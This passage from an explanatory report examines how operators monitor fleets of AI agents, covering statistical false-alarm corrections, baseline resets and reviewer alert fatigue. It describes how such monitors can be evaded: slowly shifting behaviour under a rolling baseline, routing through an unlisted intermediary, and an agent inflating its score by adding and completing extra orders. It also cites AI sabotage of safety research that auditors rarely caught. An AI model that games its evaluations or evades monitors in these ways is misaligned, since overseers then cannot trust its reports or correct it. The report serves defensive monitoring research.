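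In a simpler version of the same idea, the operator subtracts the fleet's median z-score on a metric from every agent's score each day to remove the fleet-wide shift. If an update raises the metric by exactly 1 standard deviation in every agent, this brings the number of agents beyond the limit back down from 230 to 27. But agents with different jobs will probably respond differently to an update. If the shift averages 1 but varies between agents with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 73 agents are beyond the limit after the subtraction. If it varies with a standard deviation of 1, about 340 are.

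The subtraction also removes any harmful change that the update caused in every agent. If a new model makes every coding agent more likely to skip tests, no agent stands out from the rest. The operator should therefore treat the shared shift as one alert and investigate it, instead of discarding it along with the 200 or so extra alerts it produced.

Resetting the baseline after an update allows for differences between agents, but it also builds any current misbehaviour into the new baseline. In the invented fleet, the monitor flags a misbehaving agent on 85% of days. If the operator resets the baselines while that agent is misbehaving, and its behaviour then stays the same, the monitor flags it on 5.3% of days, the same rate as for a well-behaved agent.

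A rolling baseline updates continuously. Helm and colleagues prove that, under simple assumptions, it can detect a lasting shift only until all the data in its window comes from after the shift. From then on, alarms are no more likely than before the shift. Replacing the daily limit with CUSUM doesn't avoid this if CUSUM uses the same rolling baseline, and an attacker who changes the behaviour slowly enough can keep the CUSUM total from building up.

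Recalibrating a trained detector has similar limits. Abbasi and colleagues applied detectors to a kind of work absent from their training data, then used 200 unlabelled sessions to restore the original alert rate. The logistic regression still flagged an average of 22% to 31% of harmless sessions. When the researchers assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, the neural network caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks.

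*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter procedure for agents whose monitors compare their reasoning with a validated baseline. When the provider releases a new model version, the operator suspends the affected agent, deletes the old baseline and revalidates the agent before it returns to work. This prevents an outdated baseline from causing false alarms or a false sense of security. In a fleet that runs on a single model, the procedure would also stop every agent at once.

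The operator can learn more about an update by giving the old and new versions the same requests. *RADE* (2026) measures the share of requests on which two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, declining or passing the case to a human. The new choice may be better, so a difference isn't necessarily a failure, but somebody should inspect those requests. The measure misses changes within one type of outcome, such as a correct answer becoming a wrong one, so *RADE* pairs it with a separate check of correctness. The comparison is possible only if the operator can still run the old version or has saved its responses.

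Adding context is a more direct way to tell whether a change is harmless. A reviewer who knows that an agent received a new assignment this morning can interpret a jump in its database queries. Canale and Soulis's own detector combined behaviour with the identity of the remote service. It flagged none of the nine benign workloads and found all 12 agents in most runs. These figures overstate the detector's accuracy, because the researchers had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same cases and scanned for agents within seconds of starting them.

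Context can also hide misbehaviour. In a separate test, Canale and Soulis's detector missed an agent that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary, while both behavioural rules flagged it. Similarly, a reviewer who sees a record of a planned change could dismiss an alert on an agent that an attacker hijacked that day. More information doesn't always improve a weak monitor. When Kezendirane added the list of changes to the full record, the small monitor caught 13 cheating attempts, up from ten, but flagged 20 honest failures, also up from ten.

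### Looking for anomalies or for known threats

Some experts still favour anomaly detection because it doesn't require anyone to have seen the threat before. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems operating outside human control. Three of the experts assessed which behavioural signs might reveal such a system. The researchers concluded that anomaly detection was the most practical approach. One of the three called it the best available way to find new threats, but warned that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend in with normal activity.

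Another interviewee, a security engineer, was much less optimistic. The engineer described years of attempts to flag unusual server and browser behaviour automatically, and said "we never really succeeded at that". Signatures, which are descriptions of known threats that people write and maintain, had worked better.

The case for anomaly detection rests mainly on three experts' judgement about attacks that none of them had seen, and the objection to it here comes from one engineer's experience, with no measurements on either side. All three experts considered an agent's output the most reliable sign of an attack, especially when the agent does far more than its task requires. But a harmless update could have the same effect by making every agent more thorough.

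Other evidence supports the engineer's account where the threat is known. In Axelsson's comparison of intrusion detectors, the only ones that came close to an acceptable false-positive rate were some of those that looked for known attacks. Kezendirane's two fixed rules caught all 14 attempts to cheat and flagged only one honest failure.

But in 25 new scripted runs, the agent raised its score by a method those rules didn't cover, adding extra orders to its report and completing those. The rules flagged none of these runs, and neither did Gemini, although it usually described the extra work correctly. The small Llama monitor, reading the full record without the list of changes, flagged all 25 and none of 25 honest failures, but its explanations were wrong every time, describing orders as removed. With the list added, it also flagged 15 of the honest failures.

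An operator therefore has reason to use signatures for urgent alerts and to treat unexplained deviations as leads to investigate more slowly. When an investigation uncovers a new kind of misbehaviour, the operator can write a signature for it, so that later cases can be detected even if they don't look unusual.

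## Which statistical corrections reduce false alarms, and what do they miss?

A correction for multiple testing makes each test stricter when there are many tests. If every metric follows the same bell curve, this means raising the limit on z. The agents stay in the same order, from most to least unusual, and the correction sets how far down the list the alerts go.

These methods usually work with p-values instead of z-scores. In the invented fleet, a p-value is the chance, on a normal day, of a value at least as far from the mean as the one observed. It is 0.0027 for z = 3 and about 0.0000006 for z = 5.

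### Bonferroni's correction

Bonferroni's correction divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm equally among the tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 200,000 tests, the operator allows each test a false-positive rate of 0.05/200,000, or one in four million. This works because the chance of at least one false alarm can't exceed the sum of the tests' separate chances, however the tests are correlated. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) gives the proof.

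A false-positive rate of one in four million requires a limit of 5.16 standard deviations. At that limit, the fleet would have one false alarm about every 20 days instead of 540 a day, and about 96% of alerts would be true. But a metric shifted by 4 standard deviations would have only a 12% chance of crossing the limit on a given day, compared with 84% at a limit of 3, so the monitor would detect an average of only 1.2 of the ten misbehaving agents per day.

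The result depends on which tests share the 5%. Statisticians call this set of tests a family, and the operator has to choose it:

| Tests that share the 5% | Number of tests | Limit on z | Shift of 4 caught per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one day | 20 | 3.02 | 84% |
| Whole fleet, one day | 200,000 | 5.16 | 12% |
| Whole fleet, one year | 73 million | 6.17 | 1.5% |

An operator who uses a limit of 3 is therefore already applying Bonferroni's correction, almost exactly, to each agent separately.

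Pawitan and Sjölander give the example of a cancer drug trial that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value, for a measure of how well patients function, was 0.007. Multiplying it by ten to correct for the ten comparisons gives 0.07, which is not significant at 5%. The p-value would have needed no correction if the researchers had named that measure in advance as their main interest, or given its data to another group that tested nothing else. By convention, geneticists use a p-value limit of 0.00000005 to correct for the roughly one million genetic variants tested against a trait, but do not correct for the number of traits they study.

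### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

An operator with time to review several alerts a day can tolerate a few false ones. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting the expected share of false rejections among all rejections. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the p-value at rank i a limit of (i/m) × q, where q is the target false discovery rate.
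3. Find the highest rank whose p-value is within its limit.
4. Flag that test and every test ranked before it.

Here is an invented list of ten p-values with a target of 5%:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0008 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.015 | No | Yes |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.023 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
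| 6 | 0.046 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.24 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.66 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.050 | No | No |

The procedure flags the first five tests, including two whose p-values are above their own limits. It flags all five because ten tests with a cut-off of 0.023 produce at most 0.23 false rejections on average, which is less than 5% of the five tests flagged. Bonferroni's correction would flag only the first two, and testing each at 5% without a correction would flag six.

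Benjamini and Hochberg applied their method to 15 comparisons from a trial of two heart attack treatments. Three of the differences were significant under Bonferroni's correction, and their method added a fourth, the reduction in deaths.

In the invented fleet, the gain is small because the limits loosen only as real discoveries accumulate, and there are at most ten to find each day among 200,000 tests. With a target of 5%, the procedure catches a shift of 4 standard deviations about 16% of the time, compared with 12% for Bonferroni. A target of 10% raises this to about 20%, and even a target of 50% raises it only to about 40%.

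Benjamini-Hochberg's advantage over Bonferroni grows with the number of agents. With ten times as many agents and the same prevalence, Bonferroni's limit rises to 5.57 and it detects only 6% of the shifts, while Benjamini-Hochberg still detects about 14%.

The guarantee could mislead an operator because it applies to tests, while a reviewer investigates agents. If one misbehaving agent has 19 true metric alerts and a well-behaved agent has one false alert, only 5% of the alerts are false, but half of the flagged agents are well-behaved. Giving each agent a single p-value avoids this problem.

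Second, the false discovery rate is an average over days that counts a day without alerts as zero. When nothing has changed, every alert is false, so the procedure only limits the chance of any alert that day to 5%. Suppose a monitor correctly flags one agent on each of 12 days in a year, and no agent changes on the other 353. It could raise false alarms on about 18 of those 353 days. At least 60% of the year's alerts would then be false, although the false discovery rate is no more than 5% on any day.

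### Correlated tests and eBH

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests. Later work extended it to some kinds of positive dependence, in which metrics tend to be extreme together. But some agent metrics move in opposite directions. For example, an agent that refuses more requests will probably complete fewer tasks.

If the tests can depend on each other in any way, the actual false discovery rate can exceed the target by a factor of roughly the logarithm of the number of tests, according to *Active multiple testing with proxy p-values and e-values* (2025). For 200,000 tests, that factor is about 12 or 13. The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction prevents this by dividing the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/m, where m is the number of tests. Here the sum is about 12.8, which raises the threshold for a single discovery from 5.16 to about 5.6 standard deviations.

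The eBH procedure avoids that penalty by using e-values. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when nothing is wrong, such as the money of the gambler described earlier. The procedure sorts the e-values from largest to smallest and finds the highest rank k at which

e-value at rank k ≥ number of tests / (k × target rate)

The eBH procedure then flags the k largest e-values. With ten tests and a 5% target, a single discovery requires an e-value of at least 200, while five discoveries require at least 40 each. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) collects short proofs for all three procedures. The proof for eBH holds under any dependence between the tests.

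The weakness of eBH is its low detection rate. *Boosting e-BH via conditional calibration* (2024) notes that its actual false discovery rate is often far below the target, so it is stricter than necessary. For the ten p-values above, one standard rule converts each p-value p into an e-value of 0.5/√p, which gives the smallest p-value an e-value of only 18. No test comes near its limit, so eBH flags none of the five that Benjamini-Hochberg flagged.

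Rognon-Vael and Rossell (2026), in *e-values for multiplicity control in multiverse analysis*, compared three ways of computing e-values for social science data. Converting p-values into e-values worked best, but the detection rate could still be moderate unless the samples or effects were large.

More data makes strictness much cheaper. Suppose a metric stays shifted by 4 standard deviations, and the operator tests several days together instead of one:

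| Days tested together | Bonferroni at 5% | eBH at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 4% |
| 2 | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% |

The eBH figures use the limit for a single discovery, so they are slightly low. They also assume that the operator knows the size and direction of the shift, which is optimistic. Both columns require independent days and an accurate baseline. An agent that does its damage in an hour would finish long before the third day.

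### Tests that keep arriving

Benjamini-Hochberg requires all the p-values before it can flag anything. Online methods give a decision on each test as it arrives, even when the number of later tests is unknown. The earliest, alpha-investing, treats the acceptable error as a budget. *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015) explains that each test uses some of the budget and each rejection restores some.

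SAFFRON, a later method, saves its budget for promising tests. The operator chooses a cut-off, and a test whose p-value falls below it uses none of the budget. According to *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022), SAFFRON controls the false discovery rate if the p-values of unchanged metrics are independent of each other and of all other p-values. Under a weaker condition, it controls a modified rate, which is roughly the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries. The modified rate is closer to what a reviewer experiences over a year.

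For tests with unknown dependence, Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, describe a standard rule called e-LOND. It flags test number t if

e-value ≥ 1 / (target rate × w(t) × (discoveries so far + 1))

The operator fixes the weights w(t) in advance, with a sum of at most 1. The rule limits the expected value of the highest share of false discoveries the list ever reaches, so the guarantee covers the whole stream.

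However, the tests in an endless stream have to share a finite total weight. If w(t) = 1/(t(t + 1)), which sums to 1, and there have been no discoveries, the 1,000th test needs an e-value of about 20 million. The 200,000th, at the end of the invented fleet's first day, needs about 800 billion. Xu and colleagues derive rules that flag everything e-LOND does and sometimes more, but these rules can't make up for a lack of evidence.

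*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) calls this loss of detection "alpha-death" and argues that it makes existing online methods unsuitable for finding rare anomalies. It proposes letting the influence of old tests and discoveries fade over time, so the guarantee mainly concerns recent alerts. This suits operators who mostly care about the current alert list. If somebody reviews that list once a day, running Benjamini-Hochberg on each day's tests is simpler.

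### Strict limits depend on rare values

All of these methods assume that the p-values or e-values are correct, and strict limits depend on the tails of the distribution, which the operator knows least about. With the log-normal metrics described earlier, Bonferroni's limit of 5.16 standard deviations would produce about 380 false alerts a day, although it is meant to keep the chance of having any at 5%.

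A short baseline causes a similar failure. If the metrics are normally distributed but the operator estimates each mean and standard deviation from 14 days of data, the same limit produces about 50 false alerts a day. Computing p-values from Student's t distribution restores the guarantee, but it raises the limit to about 10 estimated standard deviations, so the monitor would almost never detect a shift of 4 standard deviations.

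An operator can instead compute a conformal p-value, which doesn't assume any distribution, by counting how many normal observations are at least as extreme as the new one. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) used these p-values with Benjamini-Hochberg to check the claims of AI agents running a simulated power grid. On time steps without planted errors, the false alarm rate was within 0.17 percentage points of the intended level. The method still missed most messages that were out of date but internally consistent.

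With n normal observations, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1). Reaching Bonferroni's limit in the invented fleet would therefore take about four million normal observations of each metric. Pooling the 14-day baselines of all 10,000 agents would give only 140,000, and the agents would have to be similar enough to pool.

### One combined score per agent

The methods so far judge each metric separately. The operator can instead combine an agent's metrics into one number, which changes the order of the list. The simplest combination is the sum of the squared z-scores. For a well-behaved agent with 20 independent metrics, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with 20 degrees of freedom and averages 20. Alerting when the sum exceeds 31.2 flags 5.3% of well-behaved agents a day, the same as a separate limit of 3 on each metric's z-score.

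Which method is better depends on how misbehaviour shows up in the metrics:

| Well-behaved agents flagged per day | Effect of misbehaviour | Caught by separate limits | Caught by combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 526 | All 20 metrics shift by 1 | 37% | 78% |
| 526 | One metric shifts by 4 | 85% | 66% |
| 1 | All 20 metrics shift by 1 | 0.4% | 13% |
| 1 | One metric shifts by 4 | 29% | 7% |

The combined score adds up small changes that would each go unnoticed. But when only one metric changes, random variation in the other 19 partly hides that change.

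An operator who doesn't know whether a change will be widespread or concentrated can run both tests, allotting half of the false-positive rate to each. At the looser setting, this catches at least 69% of the widespread changes and 79% of the concentrated ones. Power grid operators use a similar pair of tests to find bad measurements. Bahi and Masrur note that one is a chi-square test of all the errors together and the other uses only the largest single error.

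The sum of squares is misleading when metrics are correlated. Suppose an agent's tool calls and token use have a correlation of 0.9. A day with both at z = 2 is fairly ordinary, whereas a day with tool calls at 2 and tokens at −2 is extraordinary, because the two normally move together. The sum of squares is 8 on both days. Hotelling's T-squared takes the correlation into account:

T² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − r²)

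With r = 0.9, this gives 4.2 for the first day and 80 for the second. Separate limits of 3 would flag neither.

With 20 metrics, T-squared requires 190 correlations. An operator can't calculate T-squared from one agent's 14-day baseline, because the formula doesn't work when there are fewer days than metrics. The operator would need a longer baseline or would have to assume that similar agents share the same correlations.

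Some ways of combining metrics can also hide a change. Rognon-Vael and Rossell describe an analysis that took the median of many estimates of how technology use relates to teenagers' well-being. This made the relationship look negligible overall, when it was close to zero for television but large for mobile phones. Squaring the changes before combining them stops rises and falls in different metrics from cancelling out, but the reviewer still has to look at the separate metrics to find out what changed.

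### An experiment with AI models

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested eBH on a related problem. The researchers had AI agents look for patterns in another model's behaviour. One task was to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and another was to find requests for which an image generator favours cats of a certain colour.

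The researchers first tried five existing approaches in which the searching agent decides what it has discovered. These ranged from asking the target model about its own behaviour to using an "investigator" that keeps a research log and adapts its questions. They then re-tested every reported pattern with 100 fresh queries. Averaged over the tasks, the estimated false discovery rate (the share of reported patterns that were spurious) ranged from about 0.4 to 0.95 across the approaches.

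The researchers then split each approach's queries, using half to find patterns and half to test them, and applied eBH with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The rates fell to around the target, though some remained above it on the image tasks. With the same total number of queries, true discoveries fell by 36% on average.

Part of this loss arises because eBH requires the operator to set a maximum number of hypotheses in advance. If the operator plans for 30 and tests only 10, each discovery needs three times as much evidence as necessary. DISCO, the paper's proposed method, uses the number actually tested. To keep the guarantee valid, it stops testing a hypothesis once the evidence is very strong or after a fixed number of rounds. Its stricter version also hides the target's answers from the part of the system that chooses what to test next.

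The table shows the average number of discoveries that held up on re-testing, with the estimated false discovery rate in brackets:

| Method | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator, no correction | 4.0 (27%) | 3.5 (53%) |
| Investigator with eBH | 3.0 (2%) | 2.4 (10%) |
| Adaptive search with eBH, maximum fixed in advance | 4.4 (1%) | 4.1 (0%) |
| DISCO | 7.1 (0%) | 6.9 (1%) |
| Adaptive search, each hypothesis judged separately | 7.9 (1%) | 5.9 (1%) |

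DISCO made over 60% more verified discoveries than the similar search with a fixed maximum. It also beat the uncorrected investigator, partly because of its correction and partly because it searched differently. On the hardest task, which tested whether a model could draw mirror images, DISCO averaged only one verified discovery.

The method in the last row ignored how many hypotheses it tested, yet it did about as well as DISCO, so these results are weak evidence that the correction helps. In a separate simulation where true patterns were rare, the uncorrected method exceeded the target false discovery rate at every level tested, while DISCO stayed within it. A fleet with one misbehaving agent in 1,000 is closer to that simulation.

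Each experiment studied a single model rather than a fleet, and most of the patterns were harmless traits. The searcher could also query the model again whenever it needed more evidence, while an operator watching agents at work often has to wait for more data. DISCO's guarantee assumes that earlier queries don't influence later answers, which agents with memory would violate. The study therefore supports using eBH to check claims about what a model does, but it doesn't show how well eBH would find a misbehaving agent in a fleet.

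### The case against correcting

Some statisticians and epidemiologists object to routine corrections. The best-known objection is Kenneth Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Rothman wrote that corrections prevent false findings but cause real ones to be missed, and that they treat chance as the default explanation for anything unexpected. He argued that scientists should be willing to follow leads that may turn out to be wrong. He also pointed out that each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of rejecting a true null hypothesis, "whether one or one billion are examined".

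Rothman (2014) argues in *Six Persistent Research Misconceptions* that it is absurd to trade false alarms for missed effects without considering how common and how serious each is, but concedes that corrections would make sense if the data were essentially random numbers.

Greenland and Hofman (2019), in *Multiple comparisons controversies are about context and costs, not frequentism versus Bayesianism*, replied that making no formal correction is "wildly impractical in large-scale searches". Following a lead takes time, and a search can produce more leads than anybody can follow. Benjamini and Hochberg had made the same point about screening chemicals for new drugs, where too many false leads burden the next stage of research. Pawitan and Sjölander describe how geneticists spent years trying to replicate links between single genes and complex diseases, mostly without success, before the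 field accepted its very strict significance threshold.

In the invented fleet, 199,990 of the 200,000 daily tests are on metrics that haven't changed, so the data are close to the random numbers for which Rothman would accept a correction. At a limit of 3, 534 agents are flagged each day. If a proper review takes half an hour, reviewing them all would take 267 hours, so the operator needs some way to shorten the list.

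This doesn't justify Bonferroni's limit. Greenland and Hofman accept it only if real effects are very unlikely and false positives also do far more harm than missed effects. The fleet meets the first condition but probably not the second, since a missed agent could leak a customer database while a false alarm wastes half an hour. Rothman is therefore right that the two errors should be weighed, for an operator as well, even though weighing them supports some correction.

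### Why harmless changes survive every correction

Statistical corrections limit false alarms about metrics that haven't changed. Under these corrections, an alert about a real but harmless change counts as a true discovery, not a false alarm.

Suppose again that 1% of the well-behaved agents have a harmless change of 10 standard deviations in one metric:

| Method | Misbehaving agents flagged | Flagged by chance | Flagged after a harmless change | Precision |
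|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of 3 | 8.5 | 521 | 100 | 1.4% |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 1.2 | 0.05 | 100 | 1.2% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 5% | 4.2 | 5.5 | 100 | 3.9% |

Only 5% of Benjamini-Hochberg's alerts are due to chance, as intended, but 96% are on agents that aren't misbehaving. The harmless changes also lower its alert threshold from about 5.1 standard deviations to 4.2, because the procedure counts them as 100 real discoveries. The lower threshold catches more misbehaving agents but also raises more chance alarms. Online methods that gain error budget from each rejection have the same weakness, so they could become more permissive just after a harmless software update.

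The operator could include harmless changes in the baseline. A p-value would then measure how often a well-behaved agent looks this unusual for any reason. In this fleet, about one well-behaved value in 2,000 is close to z = 10, so a misbehaving agent at z = 5 would have a p-value of about 0.0005. Bonferroni's limit is 2,000 times smaller than that, and Benjamini-Hochberg would flag such a value only on a day with about 2,000 discoveries. The monitor would stop raising alerts on harmless changes, but it would also almost never flag a misbehaving agent.

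## What do false alarms do to human reviewers?

An alert on a misbehaving agent helps the operator only if a reviewer recognises the misbehaviour. Reviewers make mistakes, so review is a second imperfect test:

overall detection = detection rate × chance that the reviewer recognises the case

At a limit of 3, the invented fleet's monitor flags 85% of the misbehaving agents each day. If reviewers recognise 70% of those, the operator catches 59% of all misbehaving agents.

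Recognition may itself depend on the limit. A lower limit flags more misbehaving agents, but it also sends reviewers many more false alarms, and their attention and response can decline when most alerts prove false. The usual name for this decline is alert fatigue. The recognition rates in this table are invented:

| Limit on z | Agents to review per day | Misbehaving agents among them | Share recognised | Misbehaving agents caught |
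|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 5.0 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 3 | 534 | 8.5 | 70% | 5.9 |
| 3 | 534 | 8.5 | 40% | 3.4 |
| 2 | 6,060 | 9.9 | 20% | 2.0 |

Lowering the limit from 4 to 3 adds 3.5 misbehaving agents to the list. But if reviewers then recognise only 40% of the misbehaving agents on the list, down from 90%, the operator catches fewer than before while reviewing 30 times as many agents. The lower limit is better only if reviewers still recognise more than 53% of the misbehaving agents.

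Reviewers can also confirm false alarms. Suppose that, at a limit of 3, they recognise 80% of the misbehaving agents but wrongly flag 5% of the harmless ones. They will confirm about 33 agents a day as misbehaving, of which 26 will be harmless.

Psychologists have studied several reasons why recognition might fall. People's attention fades during a long watch, they overlook things that rarely appear, and they respond less to alarms that are usually false. These effects can occur together, but they have different causes, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

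### Attention during a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators missed more German submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. Shalev's *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking* describes the test Mackworth designed. Participants watched a pointer that moved one step around a blank dial every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and they had to report each skip. Some participants watched for an hour, some for two hours, and others for two half-hour sessions with a half-hour break between them.

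In a two-hour test described in the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection fell by about 10% after the first 30 minutes and then more gradually. Participants who took a break recovered fully. A telephone message urging people to try harder also sharply improved detection. But warning them to expect more targets when an aircraft on a second display entered a "danger zone" made no difference.

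Many later experiments found the same decline, usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, but it does not appear in every task. In one series, people monitored six to 36 sources of signals for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed signals throughout. In another experiment, with three displays, the decline began with the first signal. The National Academies chapter calls the effect of complexity perplexing, so Mackworth's half hour is a poor basis for setting the length of a reviewer's shift.

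Researchers also disagree about what declines. People may become worse at telling signals from everything else (a loss of sensitivity), or they may demand stronger evidence before they report a signal (a change of criterion). Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this dispute back to 1963, when one study pointed to the criterion and another to sensitivity, although the first had found no decline in detections. Klein and Feltmate add that people may stop looking for a while, which reduces both correct and false reports and is hard to distinguish from the other two explanations.

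The explanations suggest different remedies. A reviewer whose criterion has become stricter will confirm fewer false alarms and fewer real cases, and new instructions might reverse the change. A reviewer who has stopped reading carefully needs a break. Some early researchers thought that people mainly change their criterion when events arrive slowly and mainly lose sensitivity when events arrive quickly. If so, a reviewer who judges two alerts an hour is more likely to become too strict than to lose the ability to tell real cases from false alarms.

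### Targets that rarely appear

Precision is the prevalence of misbehaviour on the reviewer's list. It is 28% at a limit of 4 and 1.6% at a limit of 3, so lowering the limit can make a fairly common target rare.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had observers search images resembling X-rays of luggage. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

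As a rough test, we can apply these rates to the fleet. If reviewers recognise 93% of the cases at a limit of 4 and 70% at a limit of 3, the operator catches 4.7 misbehaving agents a day at a limit of 4 and 5.9 at a limit of 3. Rarity on this scale removes most of the benefit of the looser limit, but the looser limit still catches more agents.

The cause of the extra misses is in dispute. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often noticed the target but had already pressed the wrong key out of habit. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among other objects, and let half of them reverse their previous answer by pressing another key:

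| Images containing a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

After people corrected their answers, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect. But each group had only ten people, and each person saw just 20 tools in the rarest condition, so the study could have missed a smaller effect. People answered in under three seconds on average, which makes slips of the finger likely.

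Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute the misses to lapses of attention instead. Letting people correct their last answer would help much less with these misses, because someone whose mind has wandered may never have noticed the target.

Experts who work more slowly can still have this problem. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal breast screening over nine months. The radiologists missed a much higher share of these cancers than six radiologists who read the same 100 cases in one session. That session may have differed from clinical work in other ways, but of these experiments, this one comes closest to the conditions of a working review team.

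Other studies of medical images found no such effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarity did not increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy. Fleck and Mitroff also cite a large radiology study from 2003 that found rarity had no significant effect on accuracy.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "absent", with an average shift in criterion of 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. The average shift may be too high because smaller studies reported larger shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

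The shift was also larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Reviewers of agents seldom get feedback that quickly, so the problem may be smaller for them than laboratory results suggest.

Reviewers may be especially likely to miss rare kinds of misbehaviour. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who often sees agents skip tests might likewise overlook the first one that steals data.

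Attempts to help people find rare targets have had limited success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including making people answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. Detection improved only with short bursts of frequent targets and feedback, which also increased false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting known cases did no better than having two people read each image.

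### Alarms that are usually false

Reviewers can also stop investigating alerts properly, or at all. This may be a reasonable response when most alerts are false. At half an hour per alert, one person can review 16 agents in an eight-hour day. At a precision of 1.6%, that person would find a misbehaving agent about once every four days, compared with four or five a day at 28%. If reviewers opened alerts only as often as alerts proved true, they would open 1.6% of them at a limit of 3, and overall detection would fall from 85% to at most 1.4%.

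Hospitals are the best-known example. Voss reports in *Waved Through* that between 85% and 99% of alarms from clinical monitors are false or require no action, and that nurses stop responding to them. Some of these alarms are correct measurements that don't call for treatment, just as some alerts in an agent fleet are accurate but need no action. However, Voss's essay is a secondary source, and the range doesn't measure how much more slowly nurses respond after a run of false alarms. An operator would need that number to fill in the table of recognition rates.

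In security operations centres, analysts watch a company's systems for attacks. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that these analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% experience burnout. Burnout can have many causes, and the figure doesn't measure missed attacks.

Measured alert counts show that proper review is sometimes impossible. At the internet company that Yu and colleagues studied, most systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, which would leave one person at most 0.3 seconds for each. England's health surveillance produced about 100 alarms a day, and epidemiologists assessed them and acted on one in 1,000. Low precision therefore doesn't always stop people from reviewing alerts, at least when the list is short enough and each alert can be judged quickly.

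### What carries over to agent logs

Unlike the skip on Mackworth's clock, which lasted only a moment, an agent's log stays available until the reviewer has finished with it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening. A reviewer whose attention lapses can reread the page, and hasty key presses should matter little in a review that takes half an hour.

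The change of criterion is more likely to carry over, because it depends on what people expect to find, and a reviewer who has just closed 60 false alarms has good reason to expect another. Expectations can also affect how a reviewer judges an agent log more than how they judge a picture of a tool, because the same action can look like misbehaviour or a sensible shortcut. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank's agent that may have broken a rule while taking on a client. The reviewer has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgement or discriminated against the client, which requires knowledge of banking as well as practice with alerts.

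Code review is a closer comparison than luggage screening. Voss cites a study of 2,500 code reviews at Cisco, in which reviewers found fewer defects when they read more than about 500 lines an hour or worked for longer than 60 to 90 minutes. Each agent in the invented fleet produces 1,000 outputs a day. Even if each output were only one line long, reading them all at 500 lines an hour would take two hours, four times as long as the 30-minute review assumed here.

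Giving reviewers more time may not be enough. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that auditors who spent up to 90 minutes on each case told sabotaged research from honest research little better than chance.

None of the experiments on vigilance or rare targets described here asked people to judge long agent logs at different levels of precision. It is therefore unknown how much recognition falls when people review such logs, and the 40% in the table could be far too pessimistic or too optimistic.

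### AI models as the first reviewers

An operator can have an AI model read the flagged logs first and pass only the suspicious ones to people. This triage could shorten the list enough to keep reviewers attentive. Suppose the model recognises 80% of the misbehaving agents and wrongly passes on 5% of the harmless ones. At a limit of 3, people would receive 33 agents a day instead of 534, and 21% of those 33 would be misbehaving.

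The model also filters out some misbehaving agents. Of the 8.5 that the monitor flags, 6.8 would reach a person, and a person who recognised 90% of those would catch 6.1. Without triage, reviewers working through the full list would have to recognise 72% of the 8.5 to catch as many.

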